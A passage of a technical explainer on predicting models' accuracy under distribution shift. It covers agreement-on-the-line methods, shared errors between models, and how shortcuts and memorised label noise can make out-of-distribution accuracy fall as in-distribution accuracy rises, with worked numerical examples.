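If the two lines coincide, the agreement line can be used in place of the accuracy line, which can't be drawn without labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues based two procedures on this substitution. The simpler one, ALine-S, works as follows.

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on ID inputs and on unlabelled shifted inputs.
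3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line, which gives a slope a and an offset b.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they do not, the predictions are unreliable.
5. For each model, calculate a × (probit of ID accuracy) + b and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of ID inputs and 80% of OOD inputs, and another pair agrees on 80% and 68%. The ID probits are 1.28 and 0.84, and the OOD probits are 0.84 and 0.47. The slope is therefore (0.84 − 0.47) / (1.28 − 0.84), or about 0.85, and the offset is about −0.25. A model with 92% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.41, which the line turns into 0.95, so its predicted OOD accuracy is about 83%. (Two points always lie on a line, so a real application needs more pairs to check the fit.)

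ALine-S uses a model's agreements only to fit the common line. The second procedure, ALine-D, also takes account of how far each pair departs from that line. For models h and h′, it sets the average of their two unknown OOD probits equal to

Φ⁻¹(agr_OOD) + a × (average of their ID accuracy probits − Φ⁻¹(agr_ID)),

where agr_ID and agr_OOD are the pair's agreements. If the first pair in the example has ID accuracies of 92% and 90%, this comes to 0.84 + 0.85 × (1.34 − 1.28), or about 0.89, which corresponds to 81%. If the same pair agreed on only 77% of OOD inputs, while many other pairs kept the slope at 0.85, the figure would fall to about 79%.

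Each such equation has two unknowns. Three models form three pairs, which give three equations, enough to solve for each model's OOD accuracy. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the values that fit them best.

On shifts with a strong agreement line, ALine-D's predictions were usually within about two percentage points of the true accuracy. The average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, but 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2. Using a pair's agreement as the estimate of its accuracy gave an error of 9.0 points on the satellite images.

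The best competing method overall was average thresholded confidence (ATC). It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID inputs above it equals the model's ID accuracy. It then predicts that OOD accuracy equals the share of shifted inputs above the same threshold. ATC was better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 1.1 points, but it did poorly for models with low OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, where ID and OOD agreement were not linearly related, ALine-D's error was 5.5 points and ATC's was 11.9.

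The models can also be checkpoints from a single run, so a developer does not need to train dozens of networks to use the method. Baek and colleagues saved a network every five passes through CIFAR-10 and predicted each checkpoint's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of 2.2 points. For a similar run on ImageNet, the error on ImageNet-V2 was 3.6 points.

### Fine-tuned models need the right kind of variety

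Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained for a long time on the ID data. Developers now more often start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it briefly. Copies fine-tuned from the same foundation model may stay so similar that they still agree after a shift, even as their accuracy falls.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: starting each copy's last layer from different random weights, shuffling the training data, and training each copy on a different 10% of the data. Only the random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the agreements still formed a line, but it lay close to the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement. ALine then predicts too small a drop in accuracy.

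The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score. The image model is CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and the language models are GPT-2 and OPT.

| Source of variety | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random last layers | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Shuffled data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
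| Different subsets of data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The method also worked across different language models. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and several others lay on the same accuracy line, and the agreement line matched it. On the Reddit questions, the method's prediction error was 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for ATC.

The study set aside shifts where the R-squared of the agreements was below 0.95, and ALine did much worse on them. On ImageNet pictures blurred as if through frosted glass, R-squared was 0.87 and ALine-D's error was 74%, against 16% for ATC. An R-squared of 0.87 is therefore reason to doubt ALine's estimates, even though it would count as a strong fit in most fields.

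The method also failed on pretraining checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, when they were tested without fine-tuning. Their ID and OOD scores were only weakly related, and so were their ID and OOD agreements. Success with CIFAR-10 checkpoints therefore does not guarantee that the method will work on a language model's checkpoints.

### What theory predicts

In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) worked out when such a line should appear in a simple kind of network. The first layer turns the input into random features, and training adjusts only the last layer. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the shift changes their covariance. Because these networks output numbers rather than classes, Lee and colleagues measured disagreement as the average squared difference between two networks' outputs.

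They proved that OOD disagreement is an exact linear function of ID disagreement, as the number of random features varies, under three conditions:

- The two networks have different random features.
- Each has more features than there are training examples.
- Training has no penalty on large weights.

Adding such a penalty makes the relation only approximate. There is no line when there are fewer features than training examples, or when two networks share their random features and differ only in their training examples. The second case loosely resembles training new last layers for CLIP on different subsets of data, although the CLIP agreements did form a line, but with the wrong slope.

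In the setting where the line is exact, disagreement and prediction error have the same slope, as Baek and colleagues had observed, but their offsets can differ. A wrong offset would make the predicted errors all too high or all too low without changing the predicted ranking of the models.

Lee and colleagues' experiments on real images are more troubling for the method. Disagreement followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17, but prediction error showed no clear line on the last two. They attribute this to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which disagreement cannot reflect. For Camelyon17, this conflicts with Baek and colleagues, who found that agreement was as scattered as accuracy. The two teams used very different models. Lee's team used simple networks that varied only in width, while Baek's used deep networks of many designs. A developer's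 choice of models can therefore affect whether agreement reveals the problem.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Agreement depends only on the inputs and the models' predictions. If every label in a two-class task switched to the other class while the inputs stayed the same, two models with 90% accuracy would fall to 10%. Their agreement would not change, so ALine would still predict 90%. Real label changes are milder, such as a hospital adopting a stricter definition of a disease, but no method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect them.

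Agreement can also mislead when the labels keep their meaning, if the models share their mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models are both wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They apply it to false claims that two language models both accept, but the algebra holds for any two classifiers.

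Suppose a shift breaks a shortcut, leaving two models in a two-class task each wrong on 40% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 16% of inputs and they agree on 52%. If both rely on the same shortcut and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, both are wrong on 37.6% and they agree on 95%. If they also agreed on 95% of ID inputs, you could not tell from their agreement that each model's accuracy had fallen from 90% on ID inputs to 60% on shifted ones.

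ALine compares agreement between models before and after the shift, so it can still work when the models share many errors on both kinds of data. Its predictions are wrong when accuracy falls but the models do not disagree more.

Language models share many errors even on ordinary tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different providers made the same confident errors more often than chance would explain.

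Choosing models from different families does little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

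Gorbett and colleagues also worked out how much shared error one can prove without labels. Their method presents claims in opposite pairs, such as "x > y" and "x < y", of which exactly one is true. If two models both accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error, and they prove that no higher minimum is possible without labels. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the method alone could prove only 11%.

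### A test on 29 datasets

Most earlier tests of label-free prediction used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and their variants. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it compared the predicted order of the models with the true order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

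| Shifted data | Agreement | ATC | Methods above 0.7 (of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| Satellite images | 0.859 | 0.964 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | 0.473 | 0.219 | 1 |
| CelebA | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |
| CheXpert | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |

Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert are examples of subpopulation shift, in which a group that is rare in the training data becomes common. In the CelebA training photographs, most people with blond hair are women, so a model can use sex as a shortcut to predict hair colour. The shifted test set contains only blond men. The Waterbirds test set contains only waterbirds photographed on land, and the CheXpert test set contains only X-rays of women who are ill.

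Yu and colleagues think the methods fail on these datasets because the models have learned the shortcut and apply it with high confidence, for example by classifying blond men as not blond. To check this, they ran five of the methods on PACS, a collection of pictures in different styles, one category at a time. All the pictures in each test set again had the same correct label, but there was no strong shortcut. Agreement now had rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

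The check is suggestive, but PACS also differs from the three failures in having seven categories, so two models that are both wrong can still disagree. In a two-class task with a single right answer, two models that are both wrong always agree. If their errors are independent, two models with 10% accuracy agree on 82% of the test set, two with 50% agree on 50%, and two with 90% agree on 82%. So when most candidates are below 50% accuracy, the better ones agree less, which may be why the predicted order on CheXpert was partly reversed.

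The Camelyon17 result also helps interpret ALine-D's average error of 5.5 points on that dataset. The two studies used different models, but predictions that are only a few points off on average can still rank the candidates in the wrong order.

### When the check is informative

Scattered agreements are a useful warning that the ID score may be a poor guide to choosing a model. Checking for them requires only the predictions of models that a developer may already have. On Camelyon17, anyone who compared the deep networks of Baek and colleagues would have seen this warning before relying on the networks' ID scores.

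A straight agreement line is good evidence for choosing by ID score when the shift, such as fog or a rebuilt test set, changes how inputs look but not which answer is right, and when the models differ enough to make different mistakes. The line is weak evidence if the labels may have changed meaning or if all the candidates could have learned the same shortcut from the same data. Baek and colleagues did not test whether agreement can reveal an inverse line. They mention that others had found negative correlations between ID and OOD accuracy, but leave those cases to later work.

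Labelling a small sample of the shifted data fills much of this gap. With 200 randomly chosen examples, the margin of error for a model with 83% accuracy is about five points either way. That is too imprecise to rank similar models, but it would be easy to detect that a model's true accuracy had fallen to 60%.

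## How shortcuts and memorised label noise reverse the relation

A model that relies on a shortcut feature can have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy than a model that ignores it. An invented example shows when this makes OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises across models.

Suppose several models sort pictures into two classes, using an object's shape and its colour. Shape points to the right class in 75% of pictures, before and after the shift. Colour points to the right class in 90% of ID pictures but in only 10% of OOD pictures. Each model follows colour on a random share p of the pictures and shape on the rest, so its accuracies in per cent are

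ID accuracy = 75(1 − p) + 90p = 75 + 15p,

OOD accuracy = 75(1 − p) + 10p = 75 − 65p.

A model that ignores colour has 75% accuracy on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures. A model that always follows colour has 90% ID accuracy and 10% OOD accuracy. Each point of ID accuracy gained from colour lowers OOD accuracy by about 4.3 points, so the models' accuracies fall on a line with a negative slope, and the model with the highest ID accuracy has the lowest OOD accuracy.

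A milder shift gives the opposite result. If colour still points to the right class in 80% of OOD pictures, OOD accuracy is 75 + 5p. Every model that uses colour loses accuracy after the shift, but the line rises because colour is still more reliable than shape. The direction of the line therefore depends on **whether the shortcut is still more accurate than the core feature after the shift**. The table shows the patterns for other values of colour's accuracy (each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy).

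| Accuracy of colour, ID and OOD | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 75, 75 | 82.5, 77.5 | 90, 80 | Rising line |
| 90% and 75% | 75, 75 | 82.5, 75 | 90, 75 | Flat line |
| 90% and 10% | 75, 75 | 82.5, 42.5 | 90, 10 | Falling line |
| 75% and 10% | 75, 75 | 75, 42.5 | 75, 10 | Vertical line |

These models differ only in how much they rely on colour. Real models also differ in skill, for example in how well they recognise shapes. Suppose two models both follow colour on half the pictures, but one recognises shapes with 60% accuracy and the other with 75%. With the severe shift, the less skilled model has 75% ID accuracy and 35% OOD accuracy, and the more skilled one has 82.5% and 42.5%. OOD accuracy now rises with ID accuracy, although the shortcut is as misleading as before. Under the same shift, OOD accuracy can therefore rise with ID accuracy among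 models that differ mainly in skill and fall with it among models that differ mainly in reliance on the shortcut.

### The same result for linear regression

Teney and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. In their setting, core features have the same relation to the target everywhere. Each shortcut feature equals the target plus random noise, and the amount of noise changes after the shift. They fit the weights to ID data. Adding one more shortcut feature always lowers the ID error, because the feature carries information about the target, but it also raises the OOD error if the amount of noise changes enough.

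The proof splits the OOD error into two parts. The first is the error that would remain with the best weights for the shifted data, and adding a feature always lowers it. The second is the additional error from using weights fitted to ID data instead. An unstable feature can raise the second part by more than it lowers the first.

For example, let the target equal a core feature plus noise with variance 1. A model that uses only the core feature has a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. Now add a shortcut that equals the target plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best prediction on ID data is 0.2 times the core feature plus 0.8 times the shortcut, which lowers the ID error to 0.2. If the standard deviation doubles to 1 after the shift, the OOD error is 0.68, so the shortcut still helps. If it rises to 2, the error is 2.6. The shortcut raises the OOD error above 1 once the standard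 deviation exceeds about 1.22, or 2.4 times its original value.

Teney and colleagues give the theorem little weight. They consider it obvious that a reversal can happen in theory, and they mainly ask whether it happens with real data.

### Falling lines in real datasets

Their main evidence is the Camelyon17 experiment described earlier, in which the retrained last layers of ten networks became less accurate at the new hospital as their ID accuracy rose. The researchers trained 1,000 of these layers, but ID accuracy varied so little that the decline was hard to see.

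To get a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained more last layers with a diversity penalty. They trained 24 layers at a time on the same features and minimised

classification loss + 10 × (sum over images and pairs of layers of ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ).

Here ∇gᵢ is the gradient of layer i's output, which measures how strongly the layer's prediction depends on each feature. The product of two gradients is large when both layers depend on the same features, so the penalty pushes the layers to use different ones. In the shape-and-colour example, the penalty would produce models with many different values of p.

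The 24,000 layers trained with the penalty covered a much wider range of ID accuracy. For some of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital clearly rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell, so the layers that did best there did not have the highest ID accuracy. The pattern was faint for other networks.

The experiment by Teney and colleagues shows that good OOD models with lower ID scores exist, but not that a developer would come across them. They chose the number of layers and the strength of the penalty to give a wide range of ID accuracy. They also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge about the task, beat both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their experiment. The trade-off therefore holds for this set of models, but better methods can avoid it.

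They also tested five other datasets with standard training methods and no diversity penalty. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and plotted a point after every pass through the data.

| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell land birds from water birds when the usual background changes | Falling |
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign research abstracts from another period to one of 172 categories | Falling |
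| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments, scored on the group with the lowest accuracy | Clear trade-off when training the whole network, very little when training only the last layer |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits from other years as male or female | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| WildTime-MIMIC | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital, using records from another period | Mostly rising |

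Teney and colleagues count four of the five as showing some reversal, but this includes Yearbook, where the relation is mostly positive.

Waterbirds is a weaker case than it looks because part of the trade-off between training methods is intended. The dataset was deliberately built with a shortcut, the pairing of birds with backgrounds, and the OOD score is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Some of the methods give all four combinations equal weight, which lowers ID accuracy somewhat to improve accuracy on the rare ones. This does not explain why the trade-off also appeared within single training runs.

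WildTime-arXiv is more convincing because nobody designed its shift, which comes only from the passage of time. The experiment does not show what changed. Models may have learned phrases that later went out of use, or learned which categories were common at the time. Either would raise accuracy on abstracts from the same period and could lower it on abstracts from another.

Teney and colleagues also found falling lines in other researchers' results. In one comparison of training methods, ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a task known for its shortcuts. They moved together on question-answering tests, where the shifts were milder. From such cases, Teney and colleagues suggest that mild shifts tend to produce rising lines, larger shifts vertical or falling lines, and extreme shifts flat lines at low accuracy. They call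 this ordering informal. In the shape-and-colour example, the size of the shift matters only through its effect on the shortcut.

### Why a study can miss a reversal

Wenzel and colleagues found no negative relation between ID and OOD scores, but Teney and colleagues argue that studies like theirs sample too narrow a range of those scores, especially if they discard models with lower ID scores. Suppose a researcher keeps only models with at least 89% ID accuracy in the shape-and-colour example with the severe shift. These models all have OOD accuracies between 10% and about 14%. The researcher would conclude that every model fails on the shifted data, although one of the discarded models has 75% OOD accuracy.

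Teney and colleagues give two examples of studies with this problem. One compared image model designs but kept only the version of each design with the best ID score. The other introduced a new benchmark and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but the models it tested all had ID accuracies of 98% to 99%.

The criticism applies only partly to Wenzel and colleagues. They tried many learning rates and training lengths, then kept four combinations that included the best performers for each of nine network designs. This probably removed some of the models that could have revealed a trade-off. But they also trained networks on just 10 or 100 images per class, so the models they kept did not all have high ID scores.

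Training on less data mostly changes a network's skill, because a network that has seen only ten images of each class is likely to be worse at using every feature. In the shape-and-colour example, differences in skill make OOD accuracy rise with ID accuracy even if the shortcut has become misleading. A study can therefore cover a wide range of ID accuracy and still miss a trade-off that depends on which features the models use.

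The results of Wenzel and colleagues are still good evidence about the choice most developers face. Among networks trained in the usual ways on image tasks, ID accuracy was the best ID-based guide to OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues accept that trade-offs may exist but think they are uncommon in test sets not designed to fool a model. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often reversals happen. The two groups disagree less about the data than about the advice to keep maximising ID accuracy, which is usually sound but can rule out the best model for a particular shift.

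### When using every feature is better

If shortcuts cause reversals, a developer could try to remove the shortcuts before training. One proposal is to keep only features that cause the outcome, because in theory the relation between an outcome and its full set of causes should stay the same in new settings, while other relations may change.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this proposal on 16 tabular prediction tasks, most of them from the TableShift collection. They used existing research to sort each task's features into groups. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect them, and high blood pressure as a consequence. They then trained models on the causes alone, on the causes and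 arguable causes together, and on all the features.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, within the margin of error. In the five tasks where some features were consequences of the outcome, adding those features to the causes improved out-of-distribution accuracy, although models trained only on the consequences sometimes did very badly after the shift.

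Nastl and Hardt offer a possible explanation. Suppose two places contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the best prediction for each kind of person is the same in both. The best predictor for one place is then also the best for the other, whether or not its features cause the outcome, so learning to predict as accurately as possible from all the features is a good strategy.

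These results are strong evidence against assuming that non-causal features are harmful, but the comparison was uneven. In the hospital mortality task, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of the 7,491 features as causes. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causes often did little beyond predicting the more common outcome. When the core features are this weak, ignoring a shortcut improves accuracy only if the shortcut fails badly. Nastl and Hardt also chose models by their ID accuracy, so they could not have found a model that used all the features and handled the shift better despite a lower ID score.

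They checked whether they had misclassified features by trying 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exceptions came from predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tests improved OOD accuracy. That skill clearly affects the answer, so a cause can also be an unreliable predictor after a shift.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three tasks in which the full set of features had the largest advantage. Many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the outcome before and after the shift, but for several supposed causes the relation changed. In the income prediction task, for example, the relation of place of birth and race to income changed a lot. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that Nastl and Hardt misclassified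 some features or that unmeasured factors affected the outcome.

Machlanski and colleagues then generated artificial data in which they could control the shift. The outcome was

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed, and s sets the strength and direction of the relation between r and the outcome. They trained models with s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better. When s became −1, which reverses the relation, the model with only the causal feature did better.

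Between these extremes, the formula shows that if x and r are independent, using r adds an error proportional to (1 − s)², while ignoring r adds one proportional to s². The two are equal at s = 0.5, so the relation must lose more than half its strength before a model does better by ignoring r. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in their simulations that causal features gave the best OOD accuracy only after a strong shift.

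### Label noise and exact fitting

**Label noise**, meaning wrong labels in the training data, can also cause a reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model memorises this noise in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. Large networks can often reach zero training error, which requires giving the wrong answer for every mislabelled example.

**Nuisance features** are properties of the input that have nothing to do with the class, such as the exact texture of a background. Unlike shortcuts, they do not predict the label in ID data, but they can help a model memorise individual examples. The reversal happens in four steps.

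1. Some training labels are wrong, so the core features point to a different answer from the label.
2. To fit these labels, the model gives weight to nuisance features that distinguish the mislabelled examples from the others.
3. On new ID data, the nuisance features push some predictions one way and some the other, and their effects largely cancel out.
4. If a shift moves many of these features in a direction that opposes the correct answer, their effects add up and change the model's predictions.

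Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on coloured MNIST, a set of coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was less than five, and they linked the digit's colour to the label. They corrupted some of the training labels and trained networks of different widths until each network fitted every training label. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but had lower OOD accuracy when there was more.

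In a larger experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 networks on satellite images. They selected the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing between the region of the world and the type of site shown, so a network could use the region as a shortcut. They also corrupted training labels with probability 0.5. The OOD test images came from a later period and did not follow the artificial pairing. The networks varied in design, width, learning rate and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

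| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Exact | Falling |
| Correct | Exact | Rising |
| Noisy | Not exact | Rising, but weaker than with correct labels |

The networks that did not fit every label had stopped training earlier, had stronger penalties or were narrower. Among them, better in-distribution scores again went with better out-of-distribution scores. Since these networks also trained on noisy data, this suggests that memorising the wrong labels reverses the relation. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because stopping early or using a narrower network can change much else about a model.

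When Sanyal and colleagues kept the label noise but removed the shortcut, which was the link between region and site, the correlation was almost zero. In this dataset, the negative correlation therefore required the shortcut, the label noise and an exact fit to that noise.

The shortcut did not reverse the relation by itself, possibly because the networks differed mainly in size and training settings, which affect skill as well as reliance on the shortcut. The amount of noise in the satellite experiment limits how far its results apply to ordinary datasets, where far fewer than half the labels are usually corrupted.

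### How small weights add up to a large error

Sanyal and colleagues also proved how large the OOD error must be for a linear classifier, which predicts a class from the sign of a weighted total. The shift leaves the core features alone and adds a random amount to each nuisance feature. The theorem uses these quantities:

- n is the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives any weight.
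- τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of those weights.
- γ is the alignment, which measures how strongly the average shift pushes against the weights.
- C is the largest margin, meaning the highest positive total that the classifier gives any example before the shift.
- σ measures how much the shift varies around its average.

If τγn is at least as large as C, the probability that the shift turns a positive total into a negative one is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

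Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

Suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, the alignment is 0.5, the maximum margin is 2 and σ is 1. With 50 nuisance features, τγ is 0.05 and C/n is 0.04. The exponent is 50 × 0.01² / 0.02 = 0.25, so the bound is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. With 200 features, C/n falls to 0.01 and the exponent rises to 200 × 0.04² / 0.02 = 16, which makes an error almost certain.

Each feature lowers the total by 0.05 on average, so n features lower it by an average of 0.05n. The random variation around that average grows only with the square root of n.

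| Nuisance features in use | Average push against the prediction | Standard deviation of the push | Lower bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.63 | 0% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.00 | 98.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 1.41 | Nearly 100% |

The lower bound is conservative. With 50 nuisance features, an example with a margin of 2 has at least a 22% chance of changing class, but the chance is 76% if the shift is normally distributed.

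The theorem assumes that the classifier has these nuisance weights but does not show where they come from. To explain them, Sanyal and colleagues analysed a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly while keeping its weights as small as possible. They proved that its largest nuisance weight cannot be small if the noise meets certain conditions. This does not fully justify the assumption, because the theorem requires every nuisance weight in use to exceed some minimum size.

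They filled the gap with simulations that had one informative feature, 299 nuisance features and wrong labels for 20% of the training examples. As the training set grew, there were more wrong labels to fit, so the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them more weight. ID accuracy rose while OOD accuracy fell. With correct labels, both accuracies rose. Collecting more data from the same noisy source can therefore make this problem worse. Teney and colleagues make a similar point about shortcuts, since a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias.

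The simulation results depend heavily on the direction of the shift, which Sanyal and colleagues chose after training each classifier so that it pushed against that classifier's weights. This choice breaks the independence assumption behind Miller and colleagues' explanation of the rising line. When Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from this worst direction, the falling line gradually disappeared, and a rising one returned as the angle approached 90 degrees.

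There is no obvious reason why a natural shift would act against the weights that a model happened to use for memorising particular examples, so label noise is unlikely to reverse the relation unless something else aligns the shift with those weights. A shortcut might align them. This would fit the near-zero correlation among satellite networks trained without a shortcut, but the experiments do not test this explanation directly.

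### Adversarial examples as an extreme shift

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail, so this distribution shift is designed to cause errors. Any feature that a small change can reverse becomes misleading, even if it is useful on ordinary data, so training a model to resist such changes can lower its accuracy on ordinary data. Teney and colleagues cite this trade-off as an extreme case of the reversal.

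Adversarial accuracy is a poor guide to performance on natural shifts, though. Across the networks that Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned, errors on adversarial images were closely related to ordinary ID errors. Once they accounted for ID accuracy, adversarial accuracy gave almost no further information about performance on natural shifts.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Most of the experiments above used classifiers trained for a single task. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from much broader data, and nobody can list all the shortcuts those data contain. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for shortcuts in a model's mistakes.

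They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that a shortcut could explain. For example, a model might say that the weather is rainy in a sunny scene because someone is holding an umbrella. The team then generated images with and without the suspected shortcut, and kept a case only if the shortcut lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. This left 124 shortcuts, each with one original image and ten generated ones.

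Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on these images and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The ordinary questions are the closest equivalent to an ID test, although the models' training data are largely unknown. Every model did much worse when a shortcut was present. The best score on the generated images with shortcuts was 51.5%, compared with 40.7% for guessing. Scores on ordinary questions ranged from 64.0% to 85.5%.

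The models' ranking was much more stable. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.79 between accuracy on ordinary questions and accuracy on the generated images with shortcuts, or about 0.74 without the weakest model on ordinary questions. Models that did better on ordinary questions therefore usually resisted these shortcuts better too, although all of them were vulnerable.

On the 124 original images, the correlation is only 0.17. Part of the difference arises because Yang and colleagues took these images from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o therefore scored just 15.3% on them, despite having the second-highest score on ordinary questions. Without GPT-4o, the correlation rises to 0.35. A test built from one strong model's errors can make that model look unusually fragile and weaken the relation between the two scores.

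Fine-tuning gave a different result from the comparison between models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on generated images with shortcuts, then tested them on shortcuts absent from those images.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Accuracy with unseen shortcuts | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, none | 39.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, shortcut images | 79.1% | 56.8% |
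| Llama 3.2 11B, shortcut images and ordinary questions | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, shortcut images | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, shortcut images and ordinary questions | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Accuracy with shortcuts rose sharply, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell. This resembles the shape-and-colour example, in which the line rises when models differ in skill and falls when they differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. Yang and colleagues conclude that some of the models' accuracy on ordinary questions may depend on shortcuts.

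That is plausible, but the fine-tuning data may also have caused some of the loss. In the shortcut images, the most obvious clue always pointed to the wrong answer, so a model could learn to reject obvious clues even when they were right. The images were also artificial, while the ordinary questions used images from existing benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen on a selection of the original images, its accuracy on the remaining originals rose from 35.2% to 45.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 81%. The gain is uncertain because each test covered only about 25 shortcuts. Llama, however, lost accuracy on ordinary questions after the same kind of training.

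## How averages over shifted data hide reversals

In most of the plots described so far, a model's score on the shifted data is its average accuracy over all examples. This average can rise with ID accuracy even when accuracy on part of that data falls sharply.

The shape-and-colour example shows how. Shape points to the right class in 75% of pictures everywhere, and colour does so in 90% of ID pictures. Suppose that colour stays 90% accurate on nine tenths of the OOD pictures but is only 10% accurate on the last tenth. For a model that follows colour on a share p of the pictures, accuracy in per cent is

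75 + 15p on the nine tenths,

75 − 65p on the last tenth, and

0.9(75 + 15p) + 0.1(75 − 65p) = 75 + 7p on all the OOD pictures.

| Reliance on colour (p) | ID accuracy | Accuracy on all OOD pictures | Accuracy on the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 10% |

Someone who saw only the averages would choose the model that always follows colour. That model gains 7 points overall but loses 65 on the last tenth of the pictures, where colour misleads. If colour misleads in a share q of the OOD pictures, overall accuracy is 75 + (15 − 80q)p, so relying more on colour (a higher p) raises the average whenever q is below 18.75%.

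Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case that could work the same way. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. At another hospital where most X-rays of collapsed lungs also come from treated patients, a model that looks for the tube could score well on average but would miss the untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

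### How OODSelect looks for a reversal

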